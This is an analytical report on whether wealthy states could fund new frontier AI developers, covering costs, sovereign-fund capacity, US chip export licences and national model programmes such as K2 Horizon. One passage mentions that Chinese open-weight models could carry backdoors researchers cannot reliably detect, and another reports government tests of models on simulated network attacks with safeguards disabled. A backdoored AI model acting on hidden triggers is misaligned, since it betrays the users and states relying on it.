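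The amount of computing power is harder to defend. Leicht assumed that the project would need about as much as one major American developer had scheduled at the time. But forecasters expected each leader to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and the project would only reach that in 2030. Leicht is right that the project would serve few customers at first, so it could use most of its capacity for research. Even so, if OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and kept using half for research, it would have as much research capacity then as the project would have in 2030. The project could narrow the gap by buying most of its chips late, because newer chips do more work per gigawatt, but it would then have less computing power in the early years.

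The staffing estimate looks a little high. Leicht allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but four years of that pay comes to $3–5 billion. Most of the estimate is $40 billion for 3,000 other technical employees, or more than $3 million a year each. He also includes $2.5 billion for about seven founders and $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits would forfeit.

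A single Gulf state would have less need to spend $80 billion on keeping the support of voters and regional interests, and it would have no $25 billion domestic AI sector to buy. Without those two items, the total falls to between $380 billion and $405 billion. The state would probably spend some of the savings on higher pay, since it would be asking researchers to move to a place with few other laboratories.

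In an interview with Reed (2026), recorded on 19 June, Leicht estimated that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the project's cost. On that basis the project would already cost close to $600 billion, and a launch at the end of 2027 would cost about $800 billion. A rise from $500 billion to $600 billion in six months is about 44 percent a year. That is well below the growth in the cloud companies' investment, so Leicht may have understated the cost of waiting.

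Leicht's timetable is also demanding. He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of launch if things go well. It would therefore have to launch by the end of 2028 to add a developer to the 2030 count, which leaves no allowance for late data centres or a failed training run.

### What the funds have

The largest sovereign wealth funds could all afford a one-gigawatt developer. The asset figures below come mainly from two Universal Asset Owners publications, *Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026), which relies on the consultancy Global SWF, and *Temasek Review 2026* (2026). The figures for Abu Dhabi's two funds, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) and L'imad, come from AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*. The figures for ADIA, GIC, Kuwait and Qatar are outside estimates because these funds publish no total.

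| Fund | Assets | $50 billion as a share | $500 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | $2.3 trillion | 2% | 22% |
| ADIA (Abu Dhabi) | $1.1 trillion | 5% | 45% |
| GIC (Singapore) | $1.1 trillion | 5% | 45% |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | $1.0 trillion | 5% | 50% |
| PIF (Saudi Arabia) | $0.9 trillion | 6% | 55% |
| QIA (Qatar) | $0.58 trillion | 9% | 86% |
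| Temasek (Singapore) | about $0.4 trillion | about 12% | about 125% |
| L'imad (Abu Dhabi) | $0.3 trillion | 17% | 167% |

Total assets exaggerate what a fund could spend on one project, because much of the wealth may be in property, infrastructure or companies that are hard to sell. Norway's fund is unusually liquid. It is the world's largest single owner of listed shares, according to Fortune's *How sparsely populated Norway amassed $1.8 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (2025), and could sell many of them quickly. PIF is much less liquid, because a large part of its portfolio is in Saudi companies and development projects. Its net profit in 2025 was $17 billion, according to Universal Asset Owners. That would have covered a one-gigawatt developer's costs for the year, but only about a seventh of the average annual cost of the $500 billion project.

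The funds' annual investment is a better guide to how much they could commit. *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reports that Gulf funds are on course to invest $136 billion in 2026, their second-highest total ever. A $500 billion project would need $125 billion a year, or more than 90 percent of what all the Gulf funds together invest across all industries. The one-gigawatt developer would need about 9 percent.

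State-owned investors worldwide put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. Mubadala invested $12.9 billion of that, Kuwait's fund $6 billion and Qatar's $4 billion. Mubadala alone could therefore pay for a one-gigawatt developer by redirecting roughly what it already invests in these areas, while Qatar's fund would have to triple its investment.

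A state could also borrow, or guarantee someone else's borrowing. When investors lent the $34.5 billion for Anthropic's chips, the chip designer Broadcom promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the unguaranteed part pays 8.5 percent. Epoch AI points out that the guaranteed debt also gets repaid first, so the guarantee explains only part of the difference in rates.

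A rich state could back its own developer's debt, as Broadcom did for Anthropic. On $38 billion of debt, this could lower interest by up to 2.75 percentage points, or about $1 billion a year, and the state would need little cash at the start. But a new laboratory would have no revenue, whereas Anthropic's was growing rapidly, so the state would be much more likely to end up paying the debt itself. Borrowing would therefore mostly delay the cost.

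### What the mandates allow

Many of these funds exist to preserve national wealth, and their rules make it hard to put a large part of it into one risky company. Norway's government may move no more than 3 percent of its fund into the national budget each year. That is about $69 billion at the fund's present size, and it has to help pay for all state spending. The fund itself invests only outside Norway and generally cannot buy shares in private companies, so it could not found a Norwegian laboratory unless its rules changed.

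ADIA has virtually no investments at home, and AGSI describes a larger domestic role as a major shift for the fund. L'imad has a more suitable mandate, since it owns Abu Dhabi companies in ports, rail and logistics, but it is the smallest fund in the table. PIF has both the assets and the domestic mandate, with a strategy for 2026 to 2030 focused on developing the Saudi economy. However, an AI laboratory would have to compete for money with infrastructure, defence and the expensive construction projects that PIF is already reassessing.

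A fund that cared only about returns would need to be very confident in a new developer's team to back it instead of buying a stake in Anthropic. At Anthropic's offer price, $50 billion would have bought about 3 percent of the company, while the same money would buy all of a new developer with no revenue and about as much computing power as Anthropic had in 2025.

Some Gulf money is already paying for data centres in the region. Abu Dhabi's G42 is developing a campus of up to 5 gigawatts with OpenAI, Nvidia and others, at a cost of around $30 billion, according to *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026). By Epoch AI's estimates, this sum would build and equip only about one gigawatt, so it probably excludes most of the chips for the full campus. The campus could make it easier for the UAE to supply computing power to a developer of its own, but it won't create one if the main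 user is OpenAI.

### War and the Gulf's budgets

The war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 makes large new commitments harder for the Gulf states. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the usual sea route for about a fifth of global oil supplies. The World Bank expects growth in the region to fall from 4.4 percent in 2025 to 1.3 percent in 2026, according to The Times Kuwait's *$25 billion surge* (2026).

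So far the funds have kept investing. Mubadala had put $26.2 billion into deals by early October, and nearly half of all Gulf sovereign investment went to the United States. Qatar's is the only Gulf fund to have slowed, by about $2 billion a quarter, according to Invest with Abu Dhabi's *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war*. Over a year, that reduction would be twice what Qatar put into AI and digitalisation in 2025.

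High oil prices help the states that can still export. Brent crude was at about $95 a barrel in late November, up from $73 when the war began. But the conflict is draining budgets across the region, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Gulf's Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe*, and Gulf investors, while still funding American AI, have tightened their terms. A fund can make fewer investments after a bad year, but it can't so easily cut funding to a developer that needs money every year until it has customers. A government at war may be reluctant to take on such an obligation.

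### Sharing the cost between states

States could pool their money, as several European governments did to back the aircraft maker Airbus. Leicht proposes an "Airbus model" of ownership, in which governments take the early risk and own the company. If it succeeds, they can sell part of it to private investors.

His core members would be the European Union, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. National treasuries would provide most of the money because private capital markets in these countries are too small. Pension funds and wealth funds could also contribute. Members could not easily withdraw their money, so a country that left early would lose its stake.

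A small group of founders, chosen for their record in research and in building organisations, would run the laboratory like a private company. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to represent its interests and pass information between it and the laboratory, but the governments would stay out of technical decisions. Leicht doesn't explain in detail who would decide if, for example, the founders wanted to release a model that one of the governments considered dangerous.

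The Gulf states would have a minor role in this plan. Countries outside the core alliance could provide money in return for guaranteed access to the models, but they would get lower priority than members and no full vote. Abu Dhabi seems to have little reason to accept these terms. Its stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI also give it little control, but it can sell them, and they have already made a large profit.

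Pooling also spreads the demand for electricity. Thirty gigawatts would be about 25 percent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Leicht's 6 gigawatts, a fifth as much, would take about 5 percent in Japan, 10 percent in France or 18 percent in Britain if one country hosted the whole project.

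No group of states has yet tried anything on this scale. Leicht told Reed that probably no treasury would happily pay its share at present, because the project has no clear customers and no obvious way to earn the money back. The United States could give each member a reason to leave, by offering one of them data centres or better access to American models and threatening the others over trade or security. It also controls the supply of chips. Leicht thinks European institutions tend to respond to such obstacles by shrinking a project until they can afford it, which leaves it too small to reach the frontier.

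Airbus also had far more time than an AI project would. It began in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. An airliner can stay in production for decades, so a late entrant can study a rival's product and still have years to sell its own. An AI model may be out of date within months. Leicht himself expects that reaching the frontier once would help for only about three months before the project needed its next model.

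Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recommend pooling for a more modest purpose. They argue that states with little existing capability cannot train models at the leaders' pace, partly because the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Their strategy combines shared regional capability with guaranteed access to foreign models, use of open-weight models and investment in skills. The strategy would cost far less than Leicht's project, but it would not add a frontier developer.

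### Could cheaper methods cut the bill?

Chinese developers are the best evidence that a newcomer could succeed with much less than $500 billion. Moonshot is just over three months behind the leader, and Z.ai is close to the six-month limit. Yet China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. Based on the August revenue figure, that would be about $10 billion a year for all six combined. They can spend more than they earn because they also raise money from investors and parent companies, but no one suggests that Moonshot's budget matches OpenAI's.

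Following the leading developers is cheaper than being one of them. A follower knows which approaches worked, so it can skip many failed experiments, and it can hire people who have already built frontier models. It can also train its model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation, which transfers some of the better model's abilities at a fraction of the original cost.

The very low costs that people sometimes quote for Chinese models are misleading, though, because they typically cover only the final training run, which costs a few million dollars. As Leicht argues, they leave out the experiments, the much larger cost of further training since 2025, and the computing power for the coding agents that now do much of a laboratory's work. Cheaper methods also help the leading developers. If a new technique halves the cost of reaching a given level of capability, OpenAI can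 use it too and spend the savings on a better model.

Money and a willingness to follow the leaders are not enough. Mistral also follows them but is more than six months behind, and Cohere is further back. The Chinese companies have advantages that a Gulf laboratory would lack, including a very large supply of local engineers and a big domestic market.

Following the leaders may also get harder. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and Leicht expects the leaders and the US government to keep more of the best systems private, which would leave a follower with less to copy. The follower would also have to use weaker coding agents than the leaders use internally, so its researchers would work more slowly and the gap could grow each year. The small gap between Moonshot and the leaders suggests that this forecast has not come true yet.

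Leicht also objects that a follower doesn't solve the problem that would lead a state to build one. If foreign models remain available, the state can buy access to something better. If foreign governments cut off access to the most powerful models, a state that owns only a second-best model is still exposed. But this objection is about national independence, and a follower within six months of the leader would still count as a new frontier developer. Leicht accepts that followers have some uses, such as giving a state secure access to a reasonably good model that it can train further on confidential data.

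A competent follower might therefore cost a capital-rich state closer to $50 billion than $500 billion, provided the leaders' models stay visible enough to learn from. Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Singapore and Norway could each spend $12 billion a year without selling a large part of their funds. Qatar could too, but less easily while the war continues.

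## How US control of chips and models limits new developers abroad

A Gulf state that set aside $12 billion a year for a frontier developer would still need the US government's permission to buy the computers. Nvidia and other American companies design most of the accelerators, the specialised chips that train large models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls their export.

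The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally requires a licence to ship the most advanced accelerators to any country. It enforces this only for certain groups of countries, according to *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Federal Register notice of a rule change that July. Those groups have long included Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, but not Norway or Singapore. BIS also enforces the requirement against companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Among capital-rich states, the requirement therefore mainly affects those in the Gulf.

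### From agreement to delivery

Approval starts with a deal between governments. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, as Freifeld reported in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*. The agreement was to run until at least 2027 and perhaps 2030. G42 would get a fifth of the chips, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest.

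In return, the UAE promised to invest in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports a commitment of $1.4 trillion over ten years, with each side expected to match the other's contributions dollar for dollar. That averages $140 billion a year, slightly more than all the Gulf's sovereign funds combined are on course to invest in 2026, so the pledge presumably includes private companies' money. The arrangement ties Abu Dhabi's chip supply to spending in the country that already has the most frontier developers.

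Even after the agreement, the Commerce Department decides which companies can buy chips. In October 2025 it approved exports to American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle, while G42's own applications remained "in limbo", according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. On 19 November, the department allowed G42 and HUMAIN to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Six months after the agreement, G42 had permission to buy about a third of its planned yearly share. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the sale as part of a broader American policy of "Compute Diplomacy", which uses chips to build alliances.

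The buyer must then meet security conditions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but gives no details. A later deal with Qatar has rules on physical access, remote access and customer identity checks. Remote access matters because a Chinese company could use American chips over the internet without importing any.

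G42 had been making concessions for years. In 2023 it agreed to reduce its presence in China or face possible penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, it also removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion and took a board seat. In February 2026 a senior US official told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a system that would let American officials check who was using its computing clusters.

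Even an approved buyer needs a finished building and enough electricity before it can use the chips. Each month of delay puts a would-be frontier developer further behind, because its rivals are installing newer, faster chips.

### An exemption that expires in April 2027

In July 2026 BIS began allowing some buyers in the UAE to import advanced accelerators without a licence. The exemption covers UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran.

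Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide and must first consult the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS notifies the applicant within five days of the decision. This is quick for export control, but a new laboratory's chip supply still depends on a political decision in Washington.

G42 and Core42 will lose their place on the list on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. If they have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply for approval again. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option is to set up a new company in the United States. G42 has made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks.

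Selling G42 to American owners would secure the chips but end Emirati control of the company. G42 might still train a frontier model under those owners, which would increase the number of frontier developers. But Abu Dhabi would have much less reason to pay for this if it wanted a developer that Washington could not direct.

### What Abu Dhabi has received

The first large project on G42's planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*. Tom's Hardware describes the whole campus as primarily for OpenAI.

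Progress has been much slower than the headline numbers suggested. In late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts were still only "expected to operate in 2026", according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. On 8 December, Khazna, G42's data-centre company, announced that it had finished the two buildings that will house this capacity. The buildings are now entering testing before regular use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nineteen months after the agreement, Khazna had built 4 percent of the planned campus. It is also close to delivering a separate 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*.

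At the ratio used earlier, 200 megawatts could power 100,000 to 120,000 Blackwell chips. The chips allowed under G42's November 2025 licence would fill 30 to 70 percent of that capacity. The range is wide because Nvidia's GB300 unit contains two processors, and it is unclear whether the licensed quantity refers to units or single processors. American companies' chips, or licence-free purchases since July, could fill the rest.

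TNW reports that Iran has threatened the Stargate data centre. The risk of a physical attack may also make a government hesitate to put all its training capacity there.

### HUMAIN's plans and Qatar's deal

In May 2025, Nvidia agreed to send HUMAIN an initial 18,000 GB300 chips, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia’s Humain*. By November, HUMAIN planned to acquire about 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*. That month's licence covered only 6 percent of the total, or 12 percent if the licence counts units with two processors, so the plan depended on many further approvals. The July 2026 exemption covers only the UAE, so it doesn't help Saudi buyers.

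HUMAIN has also promised a large part of its capacity to xAI, in which it owns a stake. xAI is the first customer for HUMAIN's planned 500-megawatt data centre. A site of that size could hold 250,000 to 300,000 Blackwell chips, nearly half of the 600,000. HUMAIN has a separate plan with the chip designer AMD that could reach one gigawatt by 2030, and it could in principle use some of that capacity to train its own models.

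Qatar later got better terms for its national company. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). QAI, Qatar's national AI company, may receive up to 100,000, and American companies' data centres in Qatar up to 200,000. QAI's share is a third, compared with the fifth planned for G42.

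### Could the buyers train a frontier model?

No published rule stops a Gulf buyer from using its chips to train a frontier model. The UAE exemption doesn't limit the number of chips and has no clause about model training, although BIS's general restrictions on certain uses and users still apply. The licences from November 2025 may be stricter, but their detailed terms are not public.

The exemption for government agencies therefore appears to let an Emirati ministry import as many accelerators as it can pay for and train a model on them. The exemption excludes state-owned companies, contractors and recipients of government grants, so a laboratory set up as a state-owned company could not do the same. The ministry could not simply import the chips for the laboratory either, because every end user needs approval. The list also omits the Technology Innovation Institute and the Mohamed bin Zayed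 University of Artificial Intelligence, two Abu Dhabi institutions that train models. If they don't count as government agencies, they would have to apply too. MGX is not on the list either, but BIS intends to review licence applications involving it favourably.

The number of chips is a bigger obstacle than the wording of the rules. The table compares the buyers' allocations with the 1.19 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The first three rows assume that each chip equals 2.5 to 5 H100s, depending on how the licences count processors. The last row uses the estimate in Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

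| Buyer and allocation | Chips | H100 equivalents | Compared with Anthropic at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42, licence of November 2025 | 35,000 | 90,000–175,000 | 7–15% |
| HUMAIN, licence of November 2025 | 35,000 | 90,000–175,000 | 7–15% |
| QAI, deal running through 2028 | 100,000 | 250,000–500,000 | 21–42% |
| G42, planned share for 2025–2027 | 300,000 | 1–1.5 million | 84–126% |

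When the Gulf deals were new, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) set two thresholds for judging them. Receiving more than about 400,000 H100 equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres. If a single company received more than a million by 2027, that could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. The November 2025 licences fall far short of both thresholds. QAI's allocation could reach the lower one, but only by the end of 2028, and both thresholds are now too low because the leading developers have grown.

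Only G42's planned share would support a serious attempt, but its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January that the first deliveries would power the initial 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the cluster for OpenAI. So G42 could own many of its chips without being free to train on them. Even if it rented none of them out, it would need five or six years to fill one gigawatt at 100,000 Blackwell chips a year. It would then reach the size of the developer costed earlier around the end of 2030 at the earliest. Later chips will each do more work, and the exemption sets no cap, so G42 could move faster if it kept its approval and bought more than its original share.

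An unnamed US official said in 2025 that the G42 deal could put the most powerful training facility of 2029 in the UAE, according to Just Security's *What comes next after Trump’s AI deals in the Gulf*. The facility would not add a frontier developer if OpenAI were its main user.

### Why the Gulf states concentrate on infrastructure

The Gulf states had good economic reasons to build data centres before models. They have abundant capital and energy, and their governments can approve huge sites quickly, but they have far fewer experienced researchers and chip designers than the United States or China. A state in this position may gain more influence as an investor and host that is hard to replace than by developing models, where it would start years behind. It can also keep some ties to both superpowers while it waits to see which one pulls ahead.

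The strategy's weak point is its assumption that others can't replace the Gulf. Anthropic's funding rounds suggest that other investors can replace its money. Its electricity and building sites are harder to replace while data centres elsewhere struggle to connect to the grid, but 200 megawatts is too little to give Abu Dhabi much influence over OpenAI. Specialising in infrastructure may also be temporary, since a state that has learned to run large clusters for others could later use one for itself. Gulf governments have kept that possibility open. AGSI observed that they remained focused on chips for their own companies and continued to release models while waiting for American licences.

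Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats the UAE as the leading example of alignment, in which a country commits to one superpower's technology in exchange for access, security and lower costs. The other strategies it describes are specialising in one part of the supply chain, sharing resources with other countries, and hedging between several suppliers. In its view, the UAE gave up hopes of full technological independence but bargained well, using its capital, energy and location to win infrastructure and access to advanced models.

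A country that aligns with a superpower is exposed if the superpower's priorities change, and it may lose access to the rival's technology. Chatham House therefore advises countries to put the terms in writing, including when either side may suspend them, and to keep enough technical skill at home to leave if necessary. G42's rolling approval falls short of this advice. Chatham House also regrets that Britain let Google buy the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and recommends that governments be able to block such sales. Abu Dhabi may be about to approve a similar sale because it sees no other way to keep its chips.

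### The fear of losing access

American control also gives other countries a reason to build their own models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

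Woodward and Rogoyski think the danger is greatest in cyber security. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that in eighteen months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. A government that defends its power grid with weaker models than its attackers use has a serious problem. But Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, which a country can fix without a frontier model.

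They conclude that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national defence, that the state that produces it can revoke access within days, and that all but a handful of countries can build only a partial sovereign alternative. A state can realistically control where models run, what data they use and who governs them. Going further is difficult because training costs are rising and two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier systems.

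A state that builds its own model to escape American control still needs American chips, so the Commerce Department could stop that project too. But a chip cutoff would take effect more slowly, because chips already delivered can keep working for years, while access to a model on an American company's servers can end overnight. A cautious government might therefore import chips while it can, even if it has no immediate plan to train a frontier model.

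The June order probably increased interest in national AI more than it increased the chance of a new frontier developer. A worried government mostly wants a good model that nobody can switch off, and it can get one without paying to match the leading developers.

### Chinese chips and open-weight models

A Gulf state could try to avoid American licences by buying Chinese accelerators. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* argues that China cannot match the American combination of chips, models and cloud services at scale. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* warns that China is improving its chips and expanding its cloud business quickly, so this advantage may not last.

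Buying many chips from Huawei would endanger the US approvals that Abu Dhabi's G42 gained by removing Huawei's equipment. Chinese chips therefore make more sense as a fallback if the US refuses to sell than as an addition to American supplies. They also weaken the threat of refusal, because Washington has to consider that a rejected customer might turn to China. But that customer could then become dependent on China, which TNW reports has been weighing export controls on its own chips and models.

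Open-weight models are an easier way to reduce dependence. A government can run one on its own computers and keep using it whatever happens to later versions. Woodward and Rogoyski find that these models are both more capable and more politically exposed than people usually assume.

As evidence on capability, they cite a July 2026 test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the ordinary versions would have given a foreign customer less of an advantage over Kimi K3 than these scores suggest. Moonshot has since released the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

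Open Chinese models probably reduce the number of new frontier developers. A state that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and adapts it to Arabic protects itself against another American cut-off at a small fraction of the cost of a frontier laboratory, so it has less reason to build one. States would have a much stronger incentive to build if China stopped releasing its best models while the United States continued to restrict its own. But new developers would then also lose the open models that make it cheap to follow the leaders.

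## What national model programmes have produced

Some governments have paid for their own models rather than rely on downloaded Chinese ones. These national programmes are the most direct evidence on whether state money can create a frontier developer, and none has created one so far. The best models, from Abu Dhabi and South Korea, came out somewhere between three and eight months behind the leaders.

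Most of the money came from government budgets and a state-backed university. The large wealth funds have mostly stayed out, except for Saudi Arabia's PIF, which owns HUMAIN.

### Adapting a model or training one from scratch

A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. A developer that trains from scratch starts with random values and adjusts them as the model processes trillions of words of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its general knowledge. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, solve problems step by step and use software tools.

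A developer can skip pretraining by downloading an open-weight model and training it further, for example on Arabic text or worked mathematics problems. This costs far less, and it may be the best way to get a good Arabic model. But most of the model's ability comes from the original developer, and the next big improvement will too. If that developer stops publishing its weights, the programme is left with an ageing model. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay in favour of national models, notes that Alibaba released two models in its popular Qwen series without their weights.

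It isn't always clear whether a model counts as a country's own. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes how South Korea disqualified the internet company Naver from its national programme because Naver's model used encoders from Qwen. Encoders are separate networks that turn images or sound into a form the main language model can process. Naver said it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. The government allowed teams to copy a foreign model's design but not its trained parameters, even in auxiliary parts. It settled on this rule only after the teams had submitted their models. For the 2030 count, a borrowed encoder would matter much less than a borrowed language model.

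### Abu Dhabi, from Falcon to K2 Horizon

Abu Dhabi has two model programmes. The older one belongs to the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body, which released Falcon 180B, one of the largest open models of its time, in September 2023. TII trained it from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), using up to 4,096 of Nvidia's A100 chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Falcon 180B, or about 4 percent of California's threshold for a frontier developer.

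TII has since put more effort into small, specialised models, and little of this work would show in the Intelligence Index. In October 2026 it announced a speech recogniser, a tool for reading Arabic documents and Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect, according to Al Bayan's *Technology Innovation Institute launches "Falcon Emirati" and Arabic AI models* (2026). Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83 percent on a test of everyday Emirati speech, figures of speech, heritage and poetry, ahead of every open model in the comparison.

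The other programme has moved towards larger models and greater independence. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. K2 Think V2 followed in January 2026, with 70 billion parameters and a new base model that the university's own Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) had trained. MBZUAI (2026) called the new version "fully sovereign". That description can only refer to the data and training, because the programme still depends on American hardware. One of its partners is the American chip company Cerebras.

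In September 2026 IFM released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI (2026) described it as the largest fully open release in history, meaning one that includes the training data, code and methods as well as the weights. But IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the technical description of the largest model, lists the data and training code as still to come. The smallest models can run on watches and phones, and MBZUAI says the three smallest are the best of their size.

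The largest model scores 31 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. Artificial Analysis doesn't give the index version beside the score, but several of the tests it lists there are also in version 5. So a university laboratory in Abu Dhabi appears to have passed Mistral (26) and nearly matched DeepSeek (32), but its best model scores less than half the leader's 65.

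In IFM's own comparisons, K2 Horizon beat Inkling, an open-weight model from the American start-up Thinking Machines, on 13 of 18 tests. It matched or beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on every test for which IFM gives both scores, but trailed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 14 of 17. It did best on tasks that involve software tools and was much weaker in science, where it solved 8.6 percent of a set of hard physics problems, compared with GLM-5.2's 20.9 percent. The three closed models IFM included were not OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest.

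Abu Dhabi's main weakness is a shortage of experienced people. Ray, Pan and Brens (2026), in *The new playbook for AI leadership*, give the UAE a high overall rating and credit its planning and state capital for its rapid progress. But they cite a Stanford index that ranks it 22nd out of 24 countries for its concentration of AI talent. IFM makes up for this shortage by hiring abroad, and has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi. State money can therefore pay for some of the missing expertise without requiring every researcher to move to the Gulf. IFM has not published a budget for K2 Horizon or the number of chips it used, so the cost is unclear.

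### Language, control and a fallback

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Singapore have been less ambitious. The Saudi data and AI authority created the ALLaM Arabic models, which HUMAIN now develops. *Against Comparative Advantage* identifies Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 as the base for HUMAIN's Arabic models. The early ALLaM versions included a 70-billion-parameter model adapted from Llama 2 and a much smaller one that the authority trained from scratch. Qatar's Fanar began with a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch and a 9-billion-parameter model adapted from Google's Gemma 2.

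Singapore's SEA-LION models cover Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. In 2023 the government announced S$70 million (about $52 million) for the programme behind them. Their developers trained the first small versions from scratch, then switched to adapting models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Adapting existing models makes sense if the aim is to serve languages that the leading developers neglect. Singapore's wealth funds, which invest for financial returns, have instead bought shares in Anthropic, presumably for many times what SEA-LION cost.

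Control is another common aim. Faisal Al Bannai, who heads the council that oversees TII, said in the institute's October announcement that having these capabilities at home gives the UAE real freedom to set its own priorities (Al Bayan). A small model that the state fully controls can meet that aim in a government office or a bank, even if it is far from the frontier.

*Against Comparative Advantage* argues for a national model as a fallback. Its author, who once worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, accepts that access to American frontier models should remain the priority. But the US government and American companies may restrict that access. Chinese open-weight models could contain backdoors, which researchers can't yet reliably detect, and American open-weight models lag behind the closed ones. A national model would keep working whatever happened abroad. It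 would also strengthen a government's position in negotiations by giving it a better alternative if talks failed.

The essay compares this to South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steelmaking, but by 1981 it was calling the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient producer. The example is a good reason not to dismiss a country for starting behind. It is weaker as a forecast, because it is one success picked in hindsight and steelmaking changes slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up. The essay proposes that national laboratories improve on the best open models rather than compete with the American leaders, so its plan could succeed without adding a frontier developer.

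### South Korea's tournament

South Korea has large technology companies, many experienced engineers and two of the world's most important memory-chip makers. If the country lacked only capital, a national model programme there should produce a lot for the money spent.

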